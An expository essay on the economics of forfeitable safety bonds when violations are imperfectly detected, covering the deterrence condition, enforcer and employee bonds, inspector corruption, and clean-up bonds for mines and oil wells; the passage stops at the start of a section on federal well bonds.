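# Forfeitable safety bonds when violations are imperfectly detected

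## How a forfeitable bond deters

A safety bond is money that a firm hands over before it begins a risky activity and loses if an inspector later finds that it broke a safety rule. If nobody finds a violation, the firm gets the money back. Building contractors, importers and mine operators have long posted various kinds of bonds. Blockchain protocols now use them too, and some proposals for regulating developers of advanced AI include them. Bonds are attractive because the firm has something to lose and has already handed over the money. But inspectors miss some violations, and a bond just large enough to deter a firm that is certain to be caught does little to deter one that expects to be caught only one time in twenty. The right size of a bond therefore depends on how often violations are detected.

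### The parties and the order of events

A bond needs a firm that posts the money, a holder that keeps it on deposit, and an auditor that checks the firm's conduct. The holder might be a regulator, a bank or a court. Sometimes one body does two of these jobs, as when a regulator both holds the deposit and inspects the firm.

The firm first posts a bond of amount B. Knowing it could lose this amount, it then decides whether to follow the safety rule. Breaking the rule brings a gain, G, which may be extra revenue but is often a saving, such as the cost of a skipped test. The auditor then checks the firm with probability a. If the firm has broken the rule, an audit finds the violation with probability d, called the sensitivity. The probability of detecting a violation is therefore p = a × d. For example, if an auditor checks one firm in ten and catches half of the violators it checks, p = 0.1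 × 0.5 = 0.05. Finally, the holder of the bond either returns it or keeps it.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 5% chance of losing $200 million as no better or worse than a certain loss of $10 million. If it complies, it gets B back and ends where it started. If it violates, it pockets G and loses B with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pB. Complying is at least as good as violating when that figure is zero or less:

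pB ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G/p.

At exact equality the firm is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume it complies. Anyone setting a real bond would want it slightly larger than the amount that produces equality.

Economists worked this out for fines. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice in which a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the risk-neutral version, in which a person commits the harmful act only if the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the fine. Replacing the fine with a bond gives the condition above. Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea of raising the penalty as detection falls to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker stated the problem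 formally and treated the probability of detection as something the authorities also choose.

The condition changes if getting caught costs the firm its gain as well as its bond. A violator then keeps G only when it escapes detection, so its expected profit is (1 − p)G − pB, and the bond needs to satisfy

B ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is just the odds against detection. At p = 0.05 those odds are 19 to 1, so the bond must be 19 times the gain. For an illustrative gain of $10 million, the two versions give these minimum bonds:

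| Detection probability p | Violator keeps the gain: G/p | Detection also takes back the gain: G(1 − p)/p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0 |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million |
| 0.05 | $200 million | $190 million |

The required bond is zero when detection is certain and also strips the gain, because a violation then earns nothing and the firm has no reason to commit one. Which column applies depends on the kind of gain. A regulator can order a firm to install the equipment it left out or hand over the profit on a sale, but it cannot easily take back a head start on a competitor. The two columns always differ by exactly G, which is large relative to the required bond when detection is good and small when detection is poor.

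The required bond grows very fast when p is low. In the same illustration, a fall in p from 1 to 0.5 adds $10 million to the G/p bond, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 adds $100 million. Errors in estimating p also matter more when p is low. If a regulator believes that p is 0.10, it will ask for a $100 million bond. If p is actually 0.05, the expected forfeiture is only $5 million, which is less than the $10 million gain, so the violation is still profitable.

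Real penalties often fall far short of this standard. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 1995 the US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns, and that the ordinary civil penalty for wrongful underpayment was 20% of the shortfall. A taxpayer who is caught also has to pay the missing tax, so the second version of the condition applies. At p = 0.017, the penalty would have to be about 58 times the shortfall to make cheating unprofitable. This estimate is rough because it assumes that audits are random and catch every shortfall. With a 20% penalty, the authorities would have to catch five out of six cheats to make cheating unprofitable.

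### Stopping a violation or charging for it

So far, this section has based the size of the bond on the violator's gain, G. Much of the literature instead bases the penalty on the harm, H, that the violation does to others, and recommends H/p. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, calls this the multiplier principle. A bond of G/p stops a violation whose gain the authorities know, whereas a penalty of H/p makes the violator bear the harm in expectation and lets them decide whether to commit the violation.

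*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives an example that shows the gap between a fine based on harm and the fine needed to secure compliance. An act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it a quarter of the time, so the harm-based fine is $4,000 and the expected fine is $1,000. Someone who gains more than $1,000 from the act will go ahead and, on this view, should, because the gain outweighs the harm. Now suppose the law requires a precaution that costs $700 and would have prevented the harm. Any fine above $2,800 secures compliance, because the expected fine then exceeds the $700 saved by skipping the precaution. The $2,800 threshold is G/p, where G is the $700 gain and p is the one-in-four chance of detection.

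Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, distinguishes acts that the law permits at a price from acts that it forbids. For a permitted act, the price should equal the victim's loss. For a forbidden act, the law should take more than the wrongdoer's gain, so that nobody who thinks it through would choose the act. One of his reasons for prohibiting acts is that money cannot make good some losses, such as the death of a child, so no price can equal the harm. For these cases, he proposes calculating liability from the required precaution. If a safety rule requires $100 of care to cut the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, liability for a death should be $100/0.0001, or $1 million. This is again a gain divided by a probability, and it represents the sum needed to remove the gain from skipping the care, not the value of the child.

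Most safety rules resemble Cooter's prohibitions. A regulator that requires a blast wall expects the operator to build it, even if the operator thinks it isn't worth it. Where the harm far exceeds the gain, eliminating violations and charging for the harm lead to the same conduct, since a firm that had to pay for the harm would not violate. Becker makes a version of this point, that the two are equivalent if harm always exceeds gain and catching offenders costs nothing. But they require deposits of different sizes. Suppose a violation gains the firm $10 million and does $1 billion of harm, and p is 0.05. The gain-based bond is $200 million and the harm-based bond is $20 billion. Many large firms could raise $200 million, but almost none could lock up $20 billion.

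That makes the gain-based rule the natural one for bonds, but Polinsky and Shavell (1993) point out in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that if the authorities underestimate the gain even slightly, the violation stays profitable however much harm it does. A court that thinks a $1,000 gain was $950 leaves the injurer $50 ahead, whether the victim lost $2,000 or $200,000. In Polinsky and Shavell's hypothetical population of a million people, whose gains and harms range evenly from $1 to $100, errors of at most a dollar in measuring both quantities cut social welfare by 32% under the gain-based rule and by less than 1% under the harm-based rule. With errors about harm of up to $25, the loss under the harm-based rule was still only 4%.

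The 32% is less alarming than it looks because the gain-based rule charges exactly the estimated gain, with no margin for error. It therefore fails for everyone whose gain the authorities understate, presumably about a third of the population when errors are a dollar either way. Polinsky and Shavell suggest adding a margin large enough to cover likely underestimates. For a bond, that margin must also be divided by p. At p = 0.05, every extra dollar of uncertainty about G adds $20 to the deposit. A regulator with only a vague idea of what the firm saves by cutting a corner, and a low chance of catching it, has to require a large deposit.

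### How a bond differs from a fine, an insurance policy and a catastrophe bond

In theory, a fine deters as well as a bond of the same size, because the firm loses the same money with the same probability. In practice, the authorities must collect a fine after the violation, when the firm may have spent the money, moved it or gone bankrupt, whereas the holder of a bond already has the money.

| Instrument | Whose money is at risk | When it is paid in | What triggers the loss |
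|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bond | The firm's own | Before the activity | A violation that the auditor finds |
| Fine | The firm's own | After a finding of violation | A violation that the authorities find |
| Liability insurance | The insurer's, above any deductible | The firm pays premiums in advance; the insurer pays after a loss | Harm that the policy covers |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside investors' | Before the event | A disaster that fits the contract's terms |

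Becker observed that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the authorities can save on policing by catching few people and punishing them heavily. In the 1998 example, a $10,000 fine at 10% detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine at 25%, and it needs fewer inspectors. Law-abiding people never pay the higher fine, so long as the courts make no mistakes, but a higher bond ties up more of a compliant firm's money. At an illustrative carrying cost of 5% a year, a $20 million bond costs a compliant firm $1 million a year and a $200 million bond costs it $10 million, as much as the violation would have earned. Regulators therefore have much less room to make up for limited auditing by raising bonds than by raising fines.

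Unlike a safety bond, insurance exists to compensate for harm, and the insurer pays rather than the firm. A fully insured firm may be more careless than an uninsured one, unless the insurer monitors its conduct and adjusts the premium, or leaves it with a large deductible. A catastrophe bond also collects money in advance, but from investors who buy it for the interest and have no control over anyone's safety practices. When a disaster happens, the investors lose their money, so the bond gives the firm no particular reason to prevent one.

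With a surety bond, which is common in construction, an outside company (the surety) guarantees the contractor's obligation for a yearly premium, often between 1% and 5% of the guaranteed sum. If the contractor defaults, the surety pays and then pursues the contractor for the money. The contractor ties up less cash than it would by posting the full sum, but the threat to the contractor depends on the surety's ability to recover what it paid.

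As the last column of the table shows, insurance and catastrophe bonds pay when harm occurs, whereas a safety bond can be forfeit for the violation alone. Polinsky and Shavell, in both of their surveys, use the example of a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The penalty has to be $10 million if the law penalises only spills, but $1 million is enough if it penalises the use of the tank, and a small firm might have that much. However, someone has to find the substandard tank before it leaks, while a spill is usually easy to notice.

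### What the simple condition takes for granted

The derivation treats p as a known number, but the firm acts on its own belief about p. The regulator may have a different belief, or neither may have much idea what p is.

It also treats p and B as interchangeable, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing. Polinsky and Shavell note that risk-averse people are easier to deter, so a smaller penalty would be enough for them. Becker used estimates from US state data on seven felonies. The probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment, and he inferred that offenders like risk. If firms behaved that way, a 5% chance of losing $200 million would deter them less than a certain loss of $10 million. Evidence about felons in the 1960s is a weak guide to companies, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on very large bonds with very rare audits.

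The condition covers a single violation, and a bond that meets it can fail to deter several violations together. Suppose a firm posts one $200 million bond and commits ten violations, each of which gains it $10 million and has an independent 5% chance of being detected. The chance that the auditor finds at least one is about 40%, so the expected forfeiture is about $80 million, while the firm gains $100 million.

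The firm must also be able to post the whole sum. Many cannot, and the firms that most need deterring are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages or penalties they would owe. The condition also assumes that the auditor never flags a compliant firm by mistake, since false flags cost honest firms money and reduce what a firm gains by complying instead of cheating. Finally, it assumes that the auditor actually carries out audits, but these are expensive, and an auditor who expects everyone to comply has little reason to do them.

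## Bonds for police officers and employees

A bond deters violations only if whoever finds them reports them, and an inspector may earn more by keeping quiet. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed a bond for enforcers. A new police officer pays a fee to join the force, earns a return on it through higher pay, and loses what remains if the department dismisses them for taking bribes. The idea applies to any employee whose employer cannot watch them all the time. Employers rarely ask for such a bond, and economists have argued about why.

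### The size of the entrance fee

Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT course slides, gives the derivation in its simplest form. An officer earns w in the police and could earn v elsewhere. Somebody offers a bribe worth G. An honest officer gets w. A corrupt one gets w + G if the department misses the bribe, which happens with probability 1 − p, and only v if the department finds it. The officer is indifferent when

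w = pv + (1 − p)(w + G), which rearranges to w − v = G(1 − p)/p.

Police pay therefore has to exceed outside pay by a premium equal to the bribe times the odds against detection. This matches the bond for a violator who loses the gain when caught, because a caught officer is left with outside pay, v, and loses the bribe, G. If the officer has already spent the bribe, or took it as a favour that nobody can reverse, the premium rises to G/p. With an illustrative bribe of $10,000 and a detection probability of p = 0.2, the premium is $40,000 if a caught officer loses the bribe and $50,000 if not.

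Paying every officer that premium, G(1 − p)/p, would be expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging officers the same amount to join. An honest officer gets it back through higher pay and so earns no more overall than in another job.

Suppose an officer serves for two years, faces a $10,000 bribe in each, and has a 20% chance of being caught and losing the bribe if he takes it. The interest rate is 5%. The officer pays a $40,000 fee on joining. At the end of each honest year, the department adds $2,000 in interest on the fee to the ordinary wage, and at the end of the second year it also returns the $40,000. Discounted at 5%, those payments are worth $40,000 on the day the officer joins. An officer caught in either year loses $42,000, so the expected loss from taking a bribe is $8,400, against an expected gain of $8,000.

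The department can't pay the fee back early. If it returned half after the first year, the officer would have only $21,000 at stake in the second year, counting interest. The expected loss would fall to $4,200, and the second bribe would be worth taking. A pension that officers lose on dismissal avoids this problem because the money stays at risk until they retire.

If honest officers are the ones who report bribes, the fee needed also depends on how many of their colleagues are corrupt. Olken gives an example where the chance of detection, p, equals the honest share of the force. Deterring a $10,000 bribe then takes a fee of $2,500 when a fifth of officers are corrupt and $40,000 when four-fifths are. If corruption rises any further, a $40,000 fee no longer deters the bribe, so more officers take bribes and detection becomes even less likely. A fee that can sustain an honest force may therefore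 fail in a corrupt one, which is why a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects.

Becker's case for rare detection and heavy penalties seems to apply here too, since honest officers get their entry fees back with interest. Olken argues against cutting audits to almost nothing, on the grounds that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause.

### Who gains from a forfeited bond

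In the two-year illustration, a department that keeps forfeited fees makes $40,000 by inventing an offence and can then sell the job again. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) describes the same temptation for private employers and concludes that workers who doubt a firm's honesty won't post large bonds with it.

The usual reply is to send the forfeited money to a third party. Baseball teams, for example, fine their players and give the proceeds to charity. Dickens and colleagues think this only partly works. An employer who can send a worker's bond to the Red Cross gains nothing from doing so, but can still threaten to do it unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. So the third party has to decide whether the worker broke the rules, as well as receive the money. Dickens and colleagues doubt that outsiders could judge this accurately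 for ordinary shirking. Accurate judgment seems more feasible for a written safety rule, because a court or tribunal can check whether the firm ran the required test.

They also doubt that fear of false claims is what limits most employers. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect could collect bigger bonds and pay lower wages, net of the bond, than small firms. But large firms pay more at every level of experience. This evidence is indirect, since large firms might pay more for many other reasons.

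An inspector may be corrupt even if the holder of the bond is honest. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, model an inspector who can take a bribe from a violator, frame an innocent person, or extort money by threatening to frame them. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the probability of detection is 11%, so honest enforcement deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100. Corrupt inspectors settle for 70% of the fine, so a violator has an 11% chance of paying $7,000, or $770 on average. But an innocent person also has a 3.3% chance of being extorted for that amount, or $231 on average. Breaking the law therefore costs only $539 more than obeying it, and deterrence falls by about half. If a forfeitable bond replaced the fine, it would have to be roughly twice as large to make up for this.

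A department can try to deter bribery by paying inspectors a reward for each violation they report, but a reward can also make framing profitable. Suppose the fine for the original offence is $10,000, the authorities discover 10% of bribes and 10% of framings, and neither the violator nor the inspector can pay a fine of more than $10,000 for corruption. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formulas, stopping bribery then takes a reward of at least $8,000, but any reward above about $1,100 makes framing profitable, so no reward stops both.

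A bond posted by the inspector helps by raising the penalty the inspector can pay. If the inspector stood to lose $50,000 for either bribery or framing, a reward of $4,000 would be enough to stop bribery, and framing would be profitable only if the reward exceeded about $5,600, so any reward between those figures would stop both. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the state should not penalise extortion, because penalties that fail to deter it raise the cost to innocent people, and penalties that succeed lead inspectors to frame them instead, which is worse.

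Becker and Stigler also proposed, more radically, letting private enforcers catch violators and keep the whole fine. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, object that this produces too much enforcement. A high fine lets a government spend less on detection, but it leads private enforcers to spend more because they keep the fine. An auditor who kept forfeited bonds would likewise carry out more audits than the regulator wanted.

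### Workers who cannot pay in advance

For a recruit who could earn $50,000 a year elsewhere, a $40,000 fee is most of a year's income. Employers have two substitutes that require no cash from the worker. They can pay more than the market wage, so that a worker who loses the job would earn less elsewhere, or they can defer part of the worker's pay until later in their career.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model is a standard treatment of the wage premium. When firms in general pay more than the market-clearing wage, some people who want jobs can't find them, and the prospect of joining them keeps workers honest. Carmichael objected in 1985 that workers could pay a bond or fee to get these jobs, which would eliminate the involuntary unemployment. Defenders of the bonding view added that the rarity of explicit bonds is weak evidence against their view, because pay that rises with seniority amounts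 to a bond.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, show that deferred pay is not a perfect substitute for an up-front bond. They treat deferred pay as a trust fund that the worker loses if the firm catches them shirking. If shirking is worth G a year to the worker and the firm detects it at a rate of p a year, the worker stays honest only when the fund holds at least G/p. An up-front bond supplies that sum on the first day. Deferred pay takes time to reach it, and until then the worker has too little to lose.

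Suppose shirking is worth $10,000 a year, p is 0.1 and the worker could earn $50,000 elsewhere. The fund has to reach $100,000. Even if the firm pays nothing at first, that takes two years, during which the worker shirks and (in the simplest version of the model) produces nothing. Over a 30-year career at the market wage, the firm pays $1.5 million for 28 years of work, or about $53,600 per year worked. If it instead promises a $100,000 premium at retirement, the worker has enough at stake from the start, and the firm gets 30 years of work for $1.6 million, which is slightly cheaper at about $53,300 a year.

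Akerlof and Katz note that deferred pay may be enough after all if new workers produce little anyway, or if the firm can start them in jobs that are easy to monitor. Otherwise the employer has to give away G/p, the same sum that a bond would only have tied up. A regulator could similarly grant a firm that is short of cash a licence so profitable that the firm would not want to lose it, but the firm's customers would probably pay for the premium.

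### Why firms still pay for monitoring

Dickens and colleagues show in a model that if large bonds can replace detection, a firm should spend nothing on catching dishonest workers. Ordinary management already catches some shirkers at no extra cost. The firm's cheapest policy is to pay the market wage, buy no further monitoring, and require a bond at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the probability that ordinary management catches a shirker.

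Real firms monitor their employees heavily, contrary to the theory. Dickens and colleagues count about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming as supervisors or inspectors in 1983. They cite a survey that put business spending on security at around $12 billion a year. Bank of America spent about $1 million a year and the time of 20 people monitoring 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Some of this spending would happen anyway, since supervisors also organise work. Expense claims are a clearer example. Firms look at every claim, although the theory predicts that they would check a few and punish cheats severely. Despite all this monitoring, employees stole an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

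Something must limit the size of bonds. Lack of cash can't fully explain this, because most workers could pay something or work their first few weeks for nothing, yet employers rarely ask them to. Another theory is that careful monitoring protects honest workers from losing their bonds by mistake. Dickens and colleagues are sceptical, partly because workers objected strongly to more accurate monitoring by computer.

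Dickens and colleagues find the legal explanation more convincing. English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes one party pay far more than the loss it caused, and a bond made larger because violations are rarely detected does that. Courts don't treat dismissal as a penalty in this sense, even when the worker loses seniority pay worth more than the damage, which may be why employers rely on it. However, they also point out that if this rule were what held employers back, many court cases should have tested its limits in employment contracts, and few have.

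Dickens and colleagues favour the explanation that people dislike punishments out of proportion to the offence. Managers hesitate to impose them, and honest workers resent an employer who demands a bond from everyone to deter a few. Dickens and colleagues only suspect this and have not measured it directly, but it seems plausible to me that it matters for safety bonds too.

The legal rule applies to contracts, so a legislature can avoid it by writing the forfeiture into a statute. Reluctance to punish is harder to overcome. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance that a violation leads to forfeiture, not just the chance that somebody notices it. If officials would always take a $100 million bond for a skipped test but would take a $200 million bond only half the time, doubling the bond adds no deterrence. Dickens and colleagues mention, in answer to a different worry, that the fraction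 forfeited could depend on how serious the offence was. This is only a partial remedy, because a small violation that inspectors rarely find still calls for a large forfeiture relative to its harm.

### Does a larger stake make up for weaker detection?

The best test would raise the penalty and lower the chance of detection so that the expected penalty stayed the same, then measure whether people broke the rules more often. The field studies in Olken's slides don't do this, but they vary detection and the size of the stake separately.

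Olken's 2007 experiment raised the chance that government auditors would inspect a village road project in Indonesia from 4% to 100%. Villages knew about the audits before construction began. Engineers took core samples of the finished roads, and the research team compared estimates of each road's actual cost with what the village reported. About 28% of reported spending on the roads' main items was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19% in villages with them. The simplest comparison falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but the drop is similar and clearer when ancillary projects are included.

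Much theft survived the audits because they led to few serious penalties. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, and seldom anything that would prove theft. In the terms used for bonds, the experiment raised a to 1 while d, the chance that an audit establishes a violation, stayed low. Bigger penalties might have helped, but only for the offences that auditors could prove. Officials also hired more of their relatives, a kind of favouritism that the auditors weren't checking. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, find the same pattern across the wider literature, where corruption responds to incentives but the effect of a policy often weakens as officials find other methods.

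Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2003 study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires gives some evidence on the effect of having more to lose. They compared the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies before and after a corruption crackdown began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10% below their old level after it eased. Some purchasing officers earned more than they could elsewhere, and so had more to lose. Their wage advantage had no statistically significant effect on prices in the intense phase, but it did once monitoring eased, when an officer with a 10% larger advantage paid roughly 2.5% less, relative to the period before the crackdown.

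I think a stake matters most when the chance of detection is moderate. Well-paid officers have little to fear when there is almost no monitoring, and even badly paid ones behave when monitoring is very intense. This is what you'd expect if deterrence depends on p times B, the probability of detection times the size of the bond, and it suggests that a big bond is unlikely to work with almost no audits. But the evidence comes from one city's hospitals, and the study didn't assign wages at random.

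A study of India's rural employment programme by Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2008) supports the basic mechanism. Officials stole by putting fake workers on the payroll. When theft from projects that paid by the day became more lucrative, officials stole less from projects that paid by the piece, apparently to avoid losing their positions and the future income they could steal.

All of this evidence concerns individuals, who stood to lose their own jobs and reputations. A company probably behaves more like the risk-neutral actor in the simple model, since it can hire people to estimate p and its shareholders can spread their losses. I'm therefore somewhat more optimistic that a large bond could make up for infrequent audits for a company than for a police officer. But the manager who decides to skip a safety test doesn't own the bond. If auditors find the violation three years later, the manager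 may have already collected a bonus for finishing early and moved to another firm. The bond deters that manager only if the company passes on some of the loss, for instance by holding back part of the bonus until the audits are over.

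## Clean-up bonds for mines and wells

A mining or drilling company may no longer exist when its site needs cleaning up, just as a manager who skips a safety test may have left the company before anyone finds out. An oil well needs plugging with cement when it runs dry, and a worked-out mine needs its land restored and sometimes its water treated. This work is due after the site has stopped earning money, and an operator that has paid out its profits can close down and leave the public to pay. US regulators therefore require many operators to post a bond before they start work, and the regulators return it after the clean-up.

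If a company drilled a well under a modern permit, the regulator knows where it is and can check whether anyone has plugged it, so the detection probability, p, is close to one. But the operator may have no assets left to lose. Underground contamination is a harder problem because it can take years to find, and by then the regulator may have returned the bond.

### Operators that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take all it has.

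Plugging a well in New Mexico costs about $250,000 on average, according to KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026), a public radio report. If a company had $60,000 left when its only well ran dry, its owners would have to put in another $190,000 to plug it. If they walked away, the company would lose at most $60,000, whether the fine was $250,000 or $5 million.

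A $250,000 bond changes this because the regulator collects it before drilling starts. Investors who expect a well to earn $2 million will put up $250,000 to get the permit, but nobody will put up that money for a dry well. Once the bond is on deposit, the owners lose as much by walking away as they would spend on plugging. A smaller bond may not be enough. If the company has $100,000 on deposit and $60,000 in the bank, walking away costs it at most $160,000 and saves it the $250,000 cost of plugging.

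Without a bond, the regulator has to compete with the company's other creditors for payment. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, explains that US bankruptcy law generally gives environmental claims no priority over other debts, though an exception for governments enforcing regulations sometimes helps. There may also be nothing left to collect, as the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet notes in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

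Some companies deliberately keep few assets that could be seized to pay for damage. Boyd describes firms that avoid retaining profits or move assets overseas. He cites Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small US corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. A company can also dissolve before the damage appears. A buyer of the whole company usually inherits its liabilities, but if the company sells its assets separately, there is often nobody left to sue.

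A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to operate carefully. Suppose an accident would do $100,000 of harm, and a $5,000 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 2%. The precaution is worth taking, since it prevents $8,000 of expected harm. But a firm with $30,000 that has to pay for any accident it causes would save only $2,400 in expected payments, so it skips the precaution. It would need $62,500 in assets before the precaution paid for itself. If the firm is liable only when it has skipped the precaution, the threshold falls to $50,000, because taking the precaution removes its risk of having to pay. Shavell proves the general version of this result.

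As with the substandard chemical tank, the bond can be smaller if the firm forfeits it for the missing precaution itself. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that the precaution is missing, a $10,000 bond is enough, and the firm with $30,000 can post it.

Firms with limited assets may also take on projects they shouldn't attempt. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and an AI developer could be in a similar position. A bond that makes the utility follow safety rules does not make it pay for the risk that remains when it complies.

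### Bonds set at the worst case

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a much larger bond. A firm starting an activity with uncertain environmental effects would deposit the current best estimate of the largest damage the activity could cause. The deposit would earn interest, and the firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened and would not happen. Otherwise the money would pay for restoration and compensation.

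Shifting the burden of proof to the firm matters at least as much as the size of the bond. Under an ordinary safety bond, a firm gets its money back unless someone finds a violation. Costanza and Perrings would keep the money until the firm had shown that it had done no damage. Suppose 90% of compliant firms and half of violators could produce convincing evidence that they had done no damage. Violating would then raise the chance of forfeiture by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%, so the bond would need to be 2.5 times the gain from violating, G. It would need to be 20 times G if the regulator had to find the violation and did so only 5% of the time. But compliant firms would lose a quarter of G on average, because 10% of them couldn't prove their case.

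Setting the bond at the worst case is harder to defend if the aim is only to deter violations. Shavell considers a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out firms that could pay for the expected damage and might operate fairly safely. A worst-case bond would also keep them out, though it would ensure that there is money to repair the damage. For plugging a well, deterrence and repair require about the same sum, because the operator saves roughly what the state then has to spend. For a chemical spill, the operator might save $5,000 on a valve and cause $5 million of damage.

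In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) applied the economics of employment bonds to environmental bonds and identified three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Moral hazard includes false claims by the holder of the bond. Legislation can remove the legal restrictions. For mines and wells, the most serious limit seems to me to be liquidity, because a firm may struggle to raise the cash.

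A bond must meet a participation condition as well as the deterrence condition: a firm that intends to comply must still find it worthwhile to operate after paying the costs of the bond. *Performance Bonds in Tropical Timber Concessions* (Kuusela, Amacher and Moeltner, 2012) gives a case where the two conditions conflict. Following every rule for low-damage logging costs a firm an extra $100 a hectare, so full compliance requires a $100 bond. Posting a bond costs the firm 15% of its value plus a fixed $5, and the firm will give up the concession if this exceeds $15. The largest bond it will post is therefore about $67. Each additional step of compliance costs more than the last, and a $67 bond secures only about 82% of full compliance. The government would have to subsidise the rest or accept some damage. Trials of logging bonds in the Philippines and Malaysia in the 1990s had disappointing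 results, which one review blamed on bonds that were too small.

Shogren and colleagues also consider trust funds, which I think suit wells better than workers. A worker can shirk from the first day, before the fund has built up, but a well's owner is tempted to abandon it mostly at the end of its life. A regulator could collect $25,000 a year from the owner of a producing well and hold $250,000 after ten years. The risk is that the well runs dry or its owner goes bankrupt early, say in year three, when the fund is still small.

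### What a surety company changes

Few operators need to hand over the full amount in cash. Boyd lists insurance, bank letters of credit, trust funds and surety bonds among the accepted alternatives, and most US programmes let a wealthy firm show instead that it has enough assets and a good credit rating. A letter of credit gives the regulator almost immediate access to the money, so the regulator doesn't have to sue for it and the operator has to argue to get it back.

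With a surety bond, the public gets its money even if the operator is broke, but the operator loses only what the surety can recover from it. If the surety recovers a share r of the bond, the deterrence condition becomes

prB ≥ G.

Suppose a surety guarantees $250,000 for the company with one dry well and $60,000 in the bank. After paying the regulator, the surety can recover at most $60,000 from the company, so r is 0.24. The owners still do better by walking away, because the company is as judgment-proof towards the surety as it was towards the state.

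Sureties protect themselves by demanding collateral. The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a proposed rule for wells on US federal land, cites small operators' difficulty in meeting heavy collateral requirements and high premiums as a reason to lower the required bonds. Both are a real burden, but a surety bond deters a firm with few other assets mostly because the firm could lose its collateral.

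A premium can deter poor conduct if it rises afterward, but a flat premium can't, since the operator pays the same amount however it behaves. If a surety charges 2% a year to an operator with a good record and 6% to one with a bad record, the difference on a $250,000 bond is $10,000 a year. That would outweigh an $8,000 yearly saving from poor maintenance, provided the surety noticed it. The surety can also refuse to cover an operator, which keeps that operator out of the business.

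Boyd sees this private scrutiny as a major benefit of the system, because sureties and insurers have their own money at risk. In Shavell's model, though, requiring full insurance leads a firm to take the right amount of care only if insurers can observe its conduct. If they can't, the firm takes no care. Insurers can check for safety equipment more easily than they can judge how well a firm trains its staff. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about compulsory coverage. A surety bond is less vulnerable to this problem than insurance because the surety can pursue the operator for repayment afterwards, but this doesn't help when the operator has no money.

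### The record in practice

Boyd collected figures on what happened when operators did not have to provide enough security. In Pennsylvania, coal companies had forfeited bonds on more than 22,000 acres, and 67% of the land that needed a bond remained unrestored. One bankrupt company, Glacial Minerals, left polluted water draining from 28 mine sites, and its bonds paid for treatment at only three. A federal study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms found that 37 had estimated obligations greater than their net worth.

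These figures come mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and Boyd attributes many of the losses to older rules. They also can't show how many more sites operators would have abandoned without bonds. Boyd concludes that the existing requirements improve deterrence and cost recovery, even though bond amounts are often too low and some forms of security are weak.

A 2001 Texas law provides a better test. It required oil and gas firms to buy private cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state administrative records and variation in the requirement to study what happened when firms could no longer escape liability so easily through bankruptcy. It compared small drillers with large ones, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. If bankruptcy protection had led small firms to take risks, they should have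 changed their behaviour most. Insurers based premiums on a firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so the law also introduced the kind of screening that Boyd describes.

Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, but Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

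The results fit the judgment-proof explanation well. The comparison with large firms helps to rule out causes that affected the whole industry equally, but not causes that might affect small firms more, such as a change in oil prices. Part of the improvement among small firms came from a change in who was producing the oil, rather than from existing operators becoming more careful. That change still reduces pollution. It also complicates the usual objection that bonds drive out small operators, since some of them may have been profitable only because other people paid for their clean-up.

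### Federal bonds for oil and gas wells

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) oversees about 91,000 wells capable of production on federal leases. It raised its minimum bonds sharply in 2024 and proposed in June 2026 to reverse the increase.

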